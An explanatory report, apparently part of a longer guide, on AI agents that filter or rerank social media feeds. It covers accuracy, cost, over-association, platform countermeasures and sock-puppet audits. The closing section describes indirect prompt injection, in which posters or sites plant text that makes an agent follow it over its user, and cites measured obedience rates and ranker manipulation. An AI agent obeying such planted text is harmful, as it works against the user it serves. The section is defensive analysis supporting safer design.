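Bouncer is a filter for X, made by the AI company Imbue, that works in browsers and on the iPhone. Users can type any phrase, including emotions such as "arrogance" and "pessimism" (Philipose, 2026, *Bouncer*).

According to its documentation, the browser version of Imbue's *Bouncer* is an extension that extracts the text and pictures from new posts as they appear on the page and sends them to a model along with the user's list of unwanted topics. The model returns the topic that each post matches, if any, and a reason. The extension hides the matching posts and adds them to a list, where the user can see what it removed and why. It also stores each result to avoid judging the same post twice.

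The default model is Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google DeepMind. According to OpenRouter's *Gemma 4 26B A4B*, it has 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Philipose says it is large enough to understand context and small enough to keep up with scrolling. Imbue runs it in its own data centre, so the company's servers receive the posts. Users who don't want this can run a smaller model in their own browser.

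Philipose gives no accuracy figures for the filters, but claims that they also retrain X's algorithm, so that after a day or two it shows fewer of the kinds of post the user is not looking at. This is plausible, because X predicts how likely people are to linger on a post, and users can't linger on hidden posts. In DiscomfortFilter's trial, the share of items that each rule had to remove fell over five days, but this is weak support because there was no comparison group, and changes in the news or in people's interests may have caused the fall.

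In *Bouncer 2.0* (2026), Imbue admits more openly that an LLM with no special training is barely better than chance at recognising AI-written text. Many users had typed phrases such as "AI slop" or "AI written", so the company trained a detector on 28,000 texts written by people, versions of them edited by LLMs, and texts that LLMs had written from scratch. On Imbue's own test set, the detector told human from AI-generated text 99.8 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 91.7 per cent when it also had to recognise LLM-edited text. A smaller version runs on an iPhone 18 and takes 120 milliseconds per post.

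Even with a perfect detector, a filter's designer would still have to decide what counts as "slop". Slop Mop, a LinkedIn filter that the developer Tom Frazier released in September 2026, judges posts by their quality, regardless of who or what wrote them. It looks for nine patterns, including empty praise, bait for replies and single lines followed by large gaps, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language report *「Slop Mop」開源擴充功能問世 助領英用戶過濾低品質內容* (2026). Signs of a personal style or practical value lower a post's slop score. Slop Mop might therefore keep a useful repair guide written by an LLM, which Bouncer's detector would remove.

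### Running cost

Judging text is cheap. Suppose each of 300 daily posts takes 400 tokens of input, made up of 100 for the post and 300 for the instructions and the user's list, and 40 tokens of output for the answer and a reason. One of the hosts that OpenRouter lists for Bouncer's model charges $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At that price, and with assumed token counts throughout, the monthly cost is:

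| What the model does | Input tokens a day | Output tokens a day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text | 120,000 | 12,000 | $0.42 |
| Also reads a picture in each post (1,000 tokens) | 420,000 | 12,000 | $1.23 |
| Reads the text and reasons at length (500 tokens) | 120,000 | 162,000 | $1.68 |
| Reads the text and checks it against sources (5,000 tokens) | 1,620,000 | 12,000 | $4.47 |

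Across the 15 hosts listed, the text-only cost ranges from $0.20 to $0.76. The last row leaves out the search engine's fees.

Frazier's estimate for Slop Mop is lower still, at about half a cent per user per day. Slop Mop uses a model built to make decisions rather than hold conversations, and analyses at most 250 posts a day for each installation. Frazier pays for this himself for now. At 100,000 users it would cost $500 a day, so a popular agent needs a source of income even if each user costs almost nothing.

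Speed is a tighter limit. The hosts list delays of 0.26 to 2.32 seconds, and people often scroll to the next post in less time, so an agent has to judge posts before they reach the screen.

### Over-association

If someone asks an agent to hide adverts that make people anxious about their health, an LLM may link the request to a doctor's explanation of chest pain and hide that too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this over-association in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*. In their example, a user dislikes the anxiety that technology marketing causes, and the filter blocks an educational post about how technology develops.

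Seven of the 24 people who used DiscomfortFilter for a week on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, noticed that it applied their rules too broadly. One had asked it to hide anything about mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and later found that it had also removed material from a novel she liked. She had to add an exception for fiction.

Zhang and colleagues' own filter, MAP-V, is designed to prevent over-association by dividing the work among several LLMs. One turns the user's complaint into a specific rule, which the user can edit before it takes effect. Another describes any picture in the post without judging it. A third compares the post's text and the picture's description with the rules. Its prompt tells it to cite words or visual details that are in the post, and not to apply a rule that fits only by inference. If the user objects to a removal, a fourth drafts an exception,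 such as one for satire.

The researchers tested MAP-V on 473 deliberately confusing posts from Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform. Two experts decided that a filter should block 92 of them and pass 381.

| Filter | Unwanted posts blocked (of 92) | Acceptable posts blocked (of 381) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 19 | 63 | 23% |
| One LLM, text only | 68 | 202 | 25% |
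| One LLM, text and pictures | 80 | 324 | 20% |
| Several LLMs, text only | 13 | 6 | 68% |
| MAP-V: several LLMs, text and pictures | 80 | 52 | 61% |

MAP-V blocked 74 per cent fewer acceptable posts than the single LLM that read only text, and it caught more unwanted posts. Giving a single LLM the pictures too made over-association worse, apparently because it had more material for loose connections.

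The ban on inference is a likelier reason for most of the drop in the fourth row than the lack of pictures. The ban prevents false alarms, but it also makes the filter miss anything that a post only implies. The researchers instead conclude from that row that a filter without pictures cannot catch posts that hide unwanted images behind harmless text. However, only 15 of the 92 unwanted posts came from the group designed to test such mismatches, and the single text-only LLM caught 68 of the 92.

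MAP-V still made both kinds of mistake. It blocked a post complaining about pointless quarrels over the film *Barbie*, because the user had asked to avoid quarrels. It also passed outfit photos of an extremely thin model, although the user had asked to avoid material that causes anxiety about appearance. The two experts at first disagreed about 100 of the 473 posts, so the right answer was often debatable.

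### Why half the removals can be mistakes

An ordinary feed contains fewer confusing posts, but it creates another problem. Suppose that 5 per cent of 300 posts are unwanted, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the rest. There are 15 unwanted posts, and the filter removes 13.5 of them on average. It also removes 14.25 of the 285 acceptable posts. Slightly more than half of the removals are therefore mistakes, although the filter judges about 95 per cent of all posts correctly. In general,

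precision = (*u* × *c*) / (*u* × *c* + (1 − *u*) × *f*)

where *u* is the share of posts that are unwanted, *c* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly removes. When *u* is small, even a low *f* produces many mistakes, because it applies to nearly the whole feed.

A builder can reduce these mistakes by having the model score how well each post matches the user's description, and removing only posts above a threshold. A stricter threshold lets more unwanted posts through. With invented rates for the other settings, the same 300 posts give:

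| Threshold | Unwanted posts caught | Acceptable posts wrongly removed | Unwanted posts removed | Acceptable posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 97% | 10% | 14.6 | 28.5 | 34% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 13.5 | 14.3 | 49% |
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 10.5 | 2.9 | 79% |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.2% | 7.5 | 0.6 | 93% |

The strict threshold lets through three more unwanted posts than the original one, but also about eleven more acceptable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the user. In the gun control experiment, one participant wanted to keep seeing infuriating comments to avoid an echo chamber. Another thought that missing an extra post hardly mattered because there were always more. MAP-V lets users set the strength of each rule separately, so someone could filter posts about a recent bereavement aggressively and political arguments lightly.

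The error rates in this example are realistic. At the low end of the results for rudeness, the models that Chou and colleagues tested caught 95 per cent of rude posts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others. In a feed where 5 per cent of posts are rude, 64 per cent of the removals would be mistakes.

The same arithmetic lowers the estimated recall of DiscomfortFilter. Each participant checked ten items that it had removed and ten that it had left. They agreed with 72 per cent of the removals and said that 13 per cent of the remaining items should have gone too. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* reports a recall of 84 per cent from this sample. But the sample contains equal numbers of removed and remaining items, whereas the tool removed only 124 of the 1,093 items that an average person saw. If the checked items were typical, it correctly removed about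 89 items per person and missed about 129, a recall of about 41 per cent.

MAP-V's field trial has a different weakness. Nineteen people used it for seven days, during which it blocked 5,103 of 66,603 posts. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 96 per cent, but they counted every block as correct unless the user appealed against it. A mask covered each blocked post, and many people probably never looked behind it. When MAP-V could not reach its main model, it used a crude image-matching program that blocked all 212 posts it handled. Users appealed against only 13 of those blocks, so this program would score 94 per cent by the same measure. The researchers say a random check after the trial supported their method, but they give no figures. A builder can get a more trustworthy number by occasionally asking users to judge a few removed posts and a few that the agent kept.

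### Effects that no single post shows

An agent needs a record of each session to notice the late-night videos described earlier, or a feed that slowly moves from posts about a hobby to posts about a grievance. The record needs to include how long the session lasted and what share of posts each topic took up, so the agent can track how those shares change over the weeks. It can then compare the record with what the user reports later.

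Such comparisons take a long time to become reliable. Suppose the cyclist answers the morning question for 30 days, and regrets 10 of the 20 evenings when quarrels about cycling appeared and 2 of the 10 evenings without them. If quarrels and regret were unrelated, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 12 per cent of the time. The quarrels might also appear mostly on nights when the cyclist is tired and stays up late anyway.

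An agent could learn about a platform's recommendations from sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users so that researchers can see what the platform shows them. Older sock puppets follow fixed scripts, which fail when a button moves. *AuditAgent*, by Su, Chen and colleagues, describes puppets controlled by an LLM. A person first demonstrates actions such as searching and swiping, and the software learns to repeat them on pages with a different layout. Each puppet is assigned interests, and it searches for them and likes or skips items accordingly until the platform has built a profile. It then browses the home page while the software records what appears.

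To test for a filter bubble, AuditAgent calculates

increase = (*N*₂ − *N*₁) / *M*

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of recommended items on the chosen topics before and after the puppet consumes such items, and *M* is the total number of recommended items. If quarrels about cycling rise from 20 to 70 out of 200, the increase is 0.25. The software reports a filter bubble if the figure exceeds a limit that the auditor has chosen. A second test has a puppet consume equal amounts of two topics and checks whether the platform then favours one. A third switches personalisation off and checks whether the mix of topics stays suspiciously similar, which would tell an ordinary user whether that setting does anything.

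Puppets can also separate causes that are mixed together in one person's history. An auditor could run two puppets with the same interests, have only one reply to quarrels, and compare their feeds after a week. Repeating this with enough pairs to average out chance differences would show the cyclist how replying tends to change the feed of an account like theirs.

A puppet audit would not show what the platform does to the cyclist's own account, which has friends, a location and years of history that a new puppet lacks. Su and colleagues describe the system but report no audits, so we don't know how closely its puppets behave like people. The filter-bubble test also treats a welcome increase in repair guides the same as an unwelcome increase in quarrels. And a puppet can record a change in the feed but not its effect on a person, such as lost sleep or a growing dislike of drivers.

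## Choosing what the agent does to the feed

Once the agent has judged a post or a whole session, it has to do something about it. Its options run roughly from mild to strong:

| Action | What it can repair | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Label a post | The user can't easily see a post's tone, source or purpose | The user reads the post anyway, or stops noticing labels |
| Reorder the feed | Good posts sit below bad ones | The platform sent no good posts |
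| Hide posts | The feed contains things the user never wants to see | The user doesn't notice mistakes, and the feed may run short |
| Replace posts | The feed has too much of one kind of material | The user liked the original better |
| Add posts from outside | The platform leaves out a subject or source | Whoever picks the sources gains influence over the user |
| Search the platform for new items | The platform has suitable items but doesn't show them | The search is slow, burdens the platform and depends on its links |
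| Limit time | Sessions last longer than the user wants | The limit comes at the wrong moment, or the user opens another app |

The agent should use the mildest action that solves the problem. For the cyclist, it might label a thread as mostly insults and leave it where it is. But a label does little for someone who already knows they will regret opening the thread.

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to altering feeds with browser extensions, also describes changing the posts themselves. An extension can change the displayed number of likes or have an LLM rewrite an aggressive post more calmly. Rewriting is more drastic than it looks, because the user would be reading words that a friend never wrote.

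### Reordering

Moving a post down is one of the easiest changes because the platform has already sent the post to the user's computer. The extension takes the post out, counts how many others the user has scrolled past, and puts it back further down. It can move every unwanted post by the same distance, such as 100 places, or move the worst ones furthest. Moving a post down 100 places effectively hides it from someone who reads 60 posts in a sitting.

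The delay is tolerable. X sends about 35 posts at a time and fetches the next batch while the user is still reading, so the user mainly waits when first opening the page. In an experiment with 1,256 X users, Piccardi and colleagues added about three seconds to that first wait, and only 1.9 per cent of participants mentioned noticing it.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *iAgent*, gave a new name to InstructAgent, the re-ranking agent described in the first section. Suppose someone shopping for books asks it for "a repair manual for an old steel bicycle, for someone with few tools". The full version works like this:

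1. An LLM reads the request and writes down useful background, such as the fact that old bicycles often have parts that recent manuals leave out. It also picks out keywords and decides whether to look anything up with outside tools.
2. The agent consults its profile of the user. To build this profile, an LLM compares an item the user chose with a random one and guesses which the user preferred. It then sees the answer, along with the user's review if there is one, and revises the profile.
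3. The LLM extracts whatever in the profile and the user's history bears on the request. Here, a past complaint about unclear diagrams matters more than a taste for crime novels.
4. The LLM reorders the platform's list to fit the request, the background and the user's interests.
5. The agent checks that the new list contains the same items as the old one. If it doesn't, the LLM tries again. This check cut the rate of errors at least twentyfold.

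A basic version leaves out the second and third steps and gives the LLM the user's raw history.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on records from 27,710 users in four datasets. Each test list contained the item the user chose next and nine random ones, so guessing would put the right item first 10 per cent of the time. They compared the agent with eight earlier methods. Some, such as SASRec, predict the next choice from past ones. Others, such as EasyRec, match the text of the request to descriptions of the items. Two use LLM agents, and one of these, AgentCF, simulates users and items.

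| Right item ranked first | Amazon books | Amazon films and TV | Goodreads | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 11% | 35% | 19% | 13% |
| EasyRec | 31% | 35% | 14% | 32% |
| AgentCF | 14% | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| iAgent, basic version | 32% | 38% | 24% | 37% |
| iAgent, with profile | 35% | 46% | 31% | 39% |

The reported 16.6 per cent is the average relative gain over the best earlier method, across four measures of ranking quality on each dataset. On Amazon books, for example, the rise from 31 to 35 per cent is a relative gain of about 14 per cent.

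### What the ranking scores leave out

These scores measure how well the agent predicts what people chose, not whether it protects them from manipulation. If a shop had pressured someone into buying a book, the agent would score higher for putting that book first than for steering the person towards a better choice.

The lists were also easier than a real feed. The other nine books were random, whereas a platform fills a feed with items it expects to tempt that particular person. An LLM had written the requests from users' reviews, so they reflected what people thought after buying the item, though Xu and colleagues removed many requests that gave the answer away.

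They also tested whether the agent could push advertisements down the list, and it did so better than the earlier methods they compared it with. But the "advertisements" were ordinary items from another dataset, such as a film in a list of books. Recognising a film among books is much easier than recognising a book that a seller has promoted with misleading claims.

Newer tests share some of these limits. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) checks whether an assistant responds to the user's steering and whether it personalises too much, but the LLM still ranks a fixed pool of candidates, and the evaluation uses near-future engagement.

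### The limit of reordering

Reordering can't add posts the platform didn't send, so it changes which posts users see only if they stop scrolling before the end of a batch. Someone who reads ten posts from a batch of 35 could see a very different feed after reordering, but even the best ten may be poor if the platform picked all 35 for engagement.

The problem is worse on shopping and film sites, where the lists are short. Sato (2021), in *Private Recommender Systems*, found that IMDb's page for *Toy Story* recommended only American films. Reordering that list could not help someone looking for animation from other countries.

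### Hiding, replacing and adding posts

Hiding suits posts that the user never wants to see, but about half of a filter's removals can be mistakes, as in the earlier example of 300 daily posts. The agent can reduce the harm by hiding only the posts it is most confident about and moving the doubtful ones down. With the strict threshold from that example, it would hide about 13 posts a day, three of them by mistake. If it used the original threshold to decide which posts to move down, it would move another 14. About 11 of those would be acceptable, but the user could still reach them by scrolling.

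An agent that replaces posts also has to find better ones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a large field experiment by Stray and colleagues, tested several ways of doing this on Facebook, X and Reddit. One replaced political content with posts that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Another replaced it with political posts that an LLM predicted supporters of both parties would value. A third added news from 95 sources on topics that interested the user, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

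People who received the stereotype-challenging posts or the added news reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Stray and colleagues suggest that the software may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they did not follow. A version that only reordered posts, raising constructive ones and lowering toxic ones, produced no clear drop in reported experience.

Replacing a personalised feed with a neutral one can also backfire. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which a platform showed some users random posts. The average user spent 35 per cent less time online over a month. But users who had previously seen the smallest amount of toxic material now saw about 13 toxic posts, compared with 10 for similar users who kept the personalised feed. Personalisation had been filtering out some toxic posts for these users, so an agent that switches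 it off could expose them to more.

The agent needs a source for any posts it adds from outside the feed. Piccardi and colleagues suggest writing new posts, watching selected accounts, or copying posts from another person's feed. Copying could reveal something private, and an artificial post needs working like and reply buttons. Watching a few accounts that publish repair guides would be simpler for the cyclist. The agent should mark the posts it adds and let the user change the list of accounts, because otherwise its maker would be choosing what the user reads as secretly as the platform does.

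An agent could also consult several services. *Recommender Systems Should Move Beyond Platform-Centric Ranking toward Personal Agent-Mediated Recommendation* (2026) argues that the agent should choose which services to ask and control what each learns about the user. In a partial prototype, being selective about both the services and the information shared with them worked better than the other ways of combining several sources.

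### Searching through the platform's own links

Sato's user-side recommenders look for new items on the platform itself. On many sites, the page for a film or product shows recommendations for related items, and their pages show more. A program can follow these recommendations from page to page without access to the platform's database or other people's histories.

Sato introduced two ways of doing this in 2021. PrivateRank reads every page in advance and favours the items that someone following links at random from the current page would reach most often. PrivateWalk starts only when the user opens a page, then follows links at random until it has enough suitable items. Starting from *Toy Story*, PrivateWalk kept *Toy Story 3* and added two other American films and three Japanese ones, including *Spirited Away*.

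*Towards Principled User-side Recommender Systems* (Sato, 2022) replaces the random walk with a systematic search called Consul. Consul takes every usable item from a page, then follows the first recommendation to the next page, and turns back at dead ends. It accepts an item only if the remaining places on the list can still meet the user's quotas.

For example, someone looking at *Terminator 2* (1991) might want six recommendations, three of them released more than ten years before or after it. The stand-in platform in Sato's experiment offered *Total Recall*, *The Matrix*, *The Terminator*, *Jurassic Park*, *Men in Black* and *The Fugitive*, all released within ten years of it. Consul accepted the first three. Accepting a fourth would have left only two places for the three films outside that range, so it searched other pages and found *Alien*, *Star Wars* and *Star Trek: The Motion Picture*.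 In 100 comparisons covering different films, crowd workers usually judged Consul's lists more varied than the platform's. In another 100, they judged Consul's lists about as relevant as the platform's or slightly less so.

Consul needs a label on every item, so a user who wants "less sentimental" films would first have to find or train a program to supply the labels.

### AgentRecommender step by step

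Sato's AgentRecommender uses an LLM to estimate these labels and decide which links to follow. Suppose the user again starts from *Terminator 2* and wants six films, three of them from 1989 or earlier. The first list below comes from the Consul experiment, and the later steps are invented.

1. The agent starts with the platform's six films. Only *The Terminator*, from 1984, is old enough.
2. The LLM sees the titles without their dates and chooses one to expand. It recognises *The Terminator* as an older film and expects its page to lead to others.
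3. The agent opens that page in the background and collects its recommendations. Suppose it finds *Aliens*, *Blade Runner*, *RoboCop* and *Predator*, along with two films it already has. It now has ten candidates.
4. The LLM chooses another film that it has not yet expanded, and the agent repeats the process until it has used up its budget of page visits.
5. The LLM selects the final six, perhaps *The Terminator*, *Aliens*, *Blade Runner*, *Total Recall*, *The Matrix* and *Jurassic Park*.

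In the main experiments, with a budget of eight and ten recommendations on each page, the agent could gather at most 90 candidates. Sato tested it with 100 users from each dataset:

| Goal for ten recommendations | Platform | iAgent | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older and five newer films | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Number of film genres | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Number of music genres | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
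| Five cheaper and five more expensive home products | 16% | 16% | 64% |

iAgent only reorders, so its results match the platform's. When AgentRecommender missed the exact balance of old and new films, it usually came close.

Expanding just one item produced a large improvement on all four goals, and a bigger budget generally improved results further. The exception was home products, where success levelled off at around 60 per cent. Sato suggests this was because the LLM could not reliably guess prices from product names. An agent on a real shopping site could read the prices from the page.

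The stand-in platform was a standard recommender that was not designed to resist the agent. A real platform could limit page visits, or show the agent different links once it recognised the pattern of visits. Sato also measured only whether the lists met the stated goals. If the goal was five old films and five new ones, a list that met it would count as a success even if the user found all ten dull. The tests of Consul also checked whether the list contained the film that the user went on to choose.

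The method would be harder to use on a social feed than on a shop or video site. An LLM can give the approximate release date of *Alien* from its training data, but it has no information about an hour-old post until it reads it. Many posts also have no page of related items to explore.

### Saving past recommendations

Opening eight extra pages for every list could keep the user waiting and burden the platform's servers. *Overhead-free User-side Recommender Systems* (Sato, 2024) had already proposed a program called RecCycle to address this problem for Consul. RecCycle saves all the recommendations, including ones the user never notices, from every page the user visits. When it needs more items, it searches this cache without contacting the platform again.

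Sato compared the methods on a set of 1,682 films, again asking for five older and five newer ones:

| Method | Pages opened | Lists containing the user's next film |
|---|---|---|
| PrivateRank | 1,682 | 9.8% |
| PrivateWalk | 283 | 8.1% |
| Consul | 31 | 10.2% |
| RecCycle | 1 | 10.2% |

RecCycle's one page is the page the user is already viewing. In the test, RecCycle had a simulated history of 100 page visits. In a similar test that balanced popular and less popular films, shorter histories lowered RecCycle's scores by at most a few per cent.

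A small trial on X suggests that a cache can still make the recommendations less relevant. On Tom Hanks's profile, X recommended six men. Sato asked for equal numbers of men and women, and Consul opened four pages and found the actresses Julia Louis-Dreyfus, Christina Applegate and Anna Kendrick. RecCycle opened no extra pages, but the three women it found were Rihanna, Lady Gaga and Katy Perry, who are better known as singers.

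Sato suggests giving AgentRecommender a cache too, but reports no test of that combination. A cache would make the agent more like an extension that only reads what the platform has sent, which is the legally safer design. But a cache contains only what the platform has already recommended. If the cyclist's feed has been full of quarrels for months, the cache will be too, and on a news site many of its items will be out of date. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to search the cache first and open a few new pages only when the cache has too few suitable items.

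### Limiting time

Better videos can still keep someone up until 3 a.m., so an agent may also need to end the session, but it is hard to choose when. In the earlier example based on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the person had an 80 per cent chance of wanting another item after each one, and so wanted five per visit on average. If the agent always stopped the feed after five items, the person would still want more in about 33 per cent of visits. In another 59 per cent, they would have had enough before the fifth item.

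A pause could work better than a fixed limit. The agent could turn off autoplay and ask every few videos whether the person wants to continue, which gives them a chance to think before deciding. Someone who keeps pressing "continue" without thinking could choose a stricter rule in advance, such as the ten-minute wait suggested earlier. The agent would need to work on every device the person uses, because otherwise they could close the laptop and keep watching on their phone.

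## How platforms, posters and organised groups respond

An agent changes what its user watches, likes and replies to. The platform's recommender learns from that behaviour, so it will adapt to the agent even if nobody at the company knows the agent exists. Platforms, posters and organised groups may also respond deliberately once enough people use agents.

### The platform learns from a filtered user

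In the example from the first section, the cyclist's feed ranked a sneering post (0.45) above a friend's brake guide (0.20) because the model predicted an 8 per cent chance that the cyclist would reply to the sneer. If an agent hides such posts, the cyclist stops replying to them, and the model may lower its estimate to 5 per cent. The sneering post's score would then fall to 0.05 + 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.15, and the platform itself would rank the guide first. Bouncer's makers claim that their filter retrains feeds in this way.

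Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, tested whether this happens on YouTube. Their sock puppets first watched about 100 videos each, for 30 seconds per video. Depending on the group, none, a quarter or half of these videos were harmful, meaning they showed sexual content, hate and harassment, or physical harm such as dangerous challenges.

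In each of 30 rounds, each puppet then collected recommendations from either YouTube's homepage or Up-Next, the list of videos to play after the current one. A classifier used each video's title and description to estimate how likely the video was to be harmful. Some puppets left the list alone. Others used downranking, which sorted the list from least to most likely to be harmful, or replacement, which swapped each video flagged as harmful for a random harmless one. The puppet then picked a video to watch, with each position 0.9 times as likely to be chosen as the one above it. In a list of 20, the top video would have an 11 per cent chance and the bottom one 1.5 per cent.

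Three treatments, three viewing histories and two interfaces made 18 conditions, with 1,000 puppets in each. The researchers measured

harmful exposure = harmful videos in the list / all videos in the list

They calculated this for the list that YouTube sent, before the puppet's software altered it. An agent could hide every harmful video from its user without changing YouTube's recommendations at all, and this measure would reveal that. On the homepage, harmful exposure changed as follows between the start and round 30, in percentage points:

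| Harmful share of starting history | No agent | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| A quarter | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Half | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

Only downranking differed reliably from having no agent. In the middle group, there was a rise of 0.6 points without an agent and a fall of 0.9 points with downranking. Replacement showed more effect in the total over all 30 rounds, cutting the harmful share of homepage recommendations by 4 to 6 per cent, but downranking cut it by 13 to 16 per cent.

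On Up-Next, neither method reliably affected the change between the first and last rounds, although downranking still lowered the total. Even without an agent, harmful videos made up less than 1 per cent of the final recommendations, so there was little to remove. Up-Next also depends more directly on the video just played.

Surprisingly, replacement did worse, even though it stopped the puppets from choosing any flagged video and downranking only made that unlikely. Li and colleagues suggest that with downranking, the puppets chose among videos YouTube had already matched to them, which strengthened its estimate of their harmless interests. Random replacements were unrelated to those interests, and the confusing signals may have led YouTube to recommend more harmful videos. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, an agent that replaces a quarrel should use something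 the cyclist already likes.

The overall effect was modest. At the end, 7.0 per cent of homepage recommendations were harmful with downranking, compared with 8.5 per cent without an agent. Most of the reduction was in the physical harm category, and neither method reliably beat having no agent in any single category. The same classifier steered the puppets and measured the result. In testing, it wrongly flagged 22 of 280 harmless videos (about 8 per cent), which is close to the share it flagged on the homepage. Some of the homepage videos counted as harmful may therefore have been harmless, although the classifier's error rate must have been much lower on Up-Next.

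Simulated users leave out much of what people do. The puppets were not signed in, and they chose videos by position, not by interest. A real person might scroll down to the demoted videos, search for them, or watch them on a phone without the agent. Thirty new choices also have more influence when the viewing history is 100 videos than when it is ten years long.

Thirty rounds are also too few to show whether a recommender that has lost one source of engagement will switch to another. For example, a cyclist who stops replying to posts that sneer at cyclists might start seeing posts that sneer at drivers. This is only a prediction, and testing it would take months of data from real accounts.

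Other people may be able to exploit the same feedback. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) shows in simulation that the posts an automated agent "likes" can gradually steer what the platform sends it. An agent that leaves liking to its user is less exposed to this.

### Platforms that detect, block or degrade the tool

Platforms can resist with technical measures as well as legal threats. The closest precedent is YouTube's campaign against ad blockers. In 2023, YouTube began asking people to turn off their blockers, and it soon moved to disabling playback, according to AdMonsters' *YouTube vs. Ad Blockers*. This worked on many people. A 2023 report listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘adblocking’ directory* describes record uninstalls of ad blockers.

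YouTube later made its site worse for people who kept using ad blockers. In June 2025, MacRumors' *YouTube's Latest Move Against Ad Blockers* (2025) described delays about as long as the blocked advertisements. In February 2026, some viewers lost access to comments and video descriptions. Android Authority's *YouTube adds new hurdles for ad blockers* (2026) attributes this to ad blockers, though it also affected some people who pay for YouTube Premium. YouTube has also started inserting advertisements into videos on its own servers, which makes it harder for browser software to separate the advertisements from the videos.

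A platform could treat feed agents in the same way. It could slow the page down, or send the feed as a single image so that an extension has no separate posts to move. These are predictions. Platforms have less reason to attack an agent that leaves advertisements in place, but if the agent gets someone to bed at midnight instead of 3 a.m., the platform still loses three hours of advertising revenue from that person.

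LinkedIn already detects browser extensions. When someone opens the site in Chrome or a related browser, a script checks for thousands of them and sends the result to LinkedIn. Tom's Hardware reports that the list grew from roughly 2,000 extensions in 2025 to 6,236. A group of LinkedIn users called the scanning corporate espionage. LinkedIn answered that it uses the data to find extensions that break its terms and to learn why some accounts fetch so much of other members' data.

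Tyler Reguly, a security researcher, examined a tenth of the extensions. He found many of them disreputable and saw no malicious intent on LinkedIn's part. He estimated that the script could detect only about 2,000 of the extensions. SecurityWeek's *BrowserGate*, which reports his findings, describes no case in which LinkedIn disabled a feed filter, but the same technique could detect such a filter.

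Some websites openly block agents that browse on their own. Amazon, which already blocks Meta's Muse, plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) relays a report by The Verge that other sites are doing the same. Some of the blocking is accidental. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that sites can mistake agents for scrapers, which are programs that copy content in bulk.

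Measures against scrapers can also cut off ordinary readers. Reddit announced that it would close its RSS feeds, which let outside software collect new posts, on 13 November 2026. It told the people who relied on them that there is "no replacement" (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). An agent that relied on the feeds would need another way to collect posts.

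The extensions that Piccardi and colleagues describe intercept the page's requests for posts, so a platform could break them all at once by changing those requests. It could also move people into its app, where extensions do not work, for example by reserving new features for the app, although platforms also have other reasons to do that. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues could recruit only people who did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a desktop computer. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

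### Posts written to get past the agent

Posters already adapt to what the ranking formula promotes, and they will probably adapt to popular agents too. If agents filter out insults, a poster can make the same attack in polite language or put it in a picture.

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) analyses a similar problem for auditors. If an auditor publishes its scoring rule, a platform can replace a flagged item with a reworded version that scores lower but does just as much harm. The result is theoretical, but the reasoning applies to any filter with a public rule. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) provides laboratory evidence that rewritten posts can mislead LLMs used to detect automated accounts.

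A builder who publishes the agent's code to earn users' trust also lets posters read it and look for ways around it. Users' personal instructions help somewhat, because a poster can test a draft against one popular default filter but not against the private instructions of 100,000 people.

Prompt injection is a more direct method, in which a poster, or the site itself, puts text in the content to make an AI agent follow that text instead of its user's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed cases from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources. Some were meant to improve a company's or person's reputation, and others to protect a site's data or expose automated visitors. About 70 per cent were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

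Few of the injections came from ordinary users. In the main collection, site operators had placed 81 per cent of them, while comments and social media posts accounted for 220 of 12,075, or 1.8 per cent. But the search covered the public web, so it would have missed most posts that people can read only after logging in. It also relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections with unusual wording.

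Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether 13 models would obey such text while summarising a page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text had the highest rate of obeying it, at 8 per cent. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the input preserved the page's structure.

To see what such rates could mean for a feed, suppose that one post in 1,000 contains an injection and that the agent obeys 1 per cent of them. Someone who sees 300 posts a day would then face

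300 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.003 successful injections a day,

or about one a year. With a million users, the same agent would suffer 3,000 a day. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. If it can only reorder posts, an injection might push an advertisement to the top of the feed. If it can also send messages or buy things, one success a year may be too many.

A builder should therefore give the agent as few powers as possible. Scoring each post separately also helps. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how text in one document can raise that document's rank when an LLM compares several at once. With separate scoring, text in a post might still inflate that post's score, but it could not lower other posts' scores.

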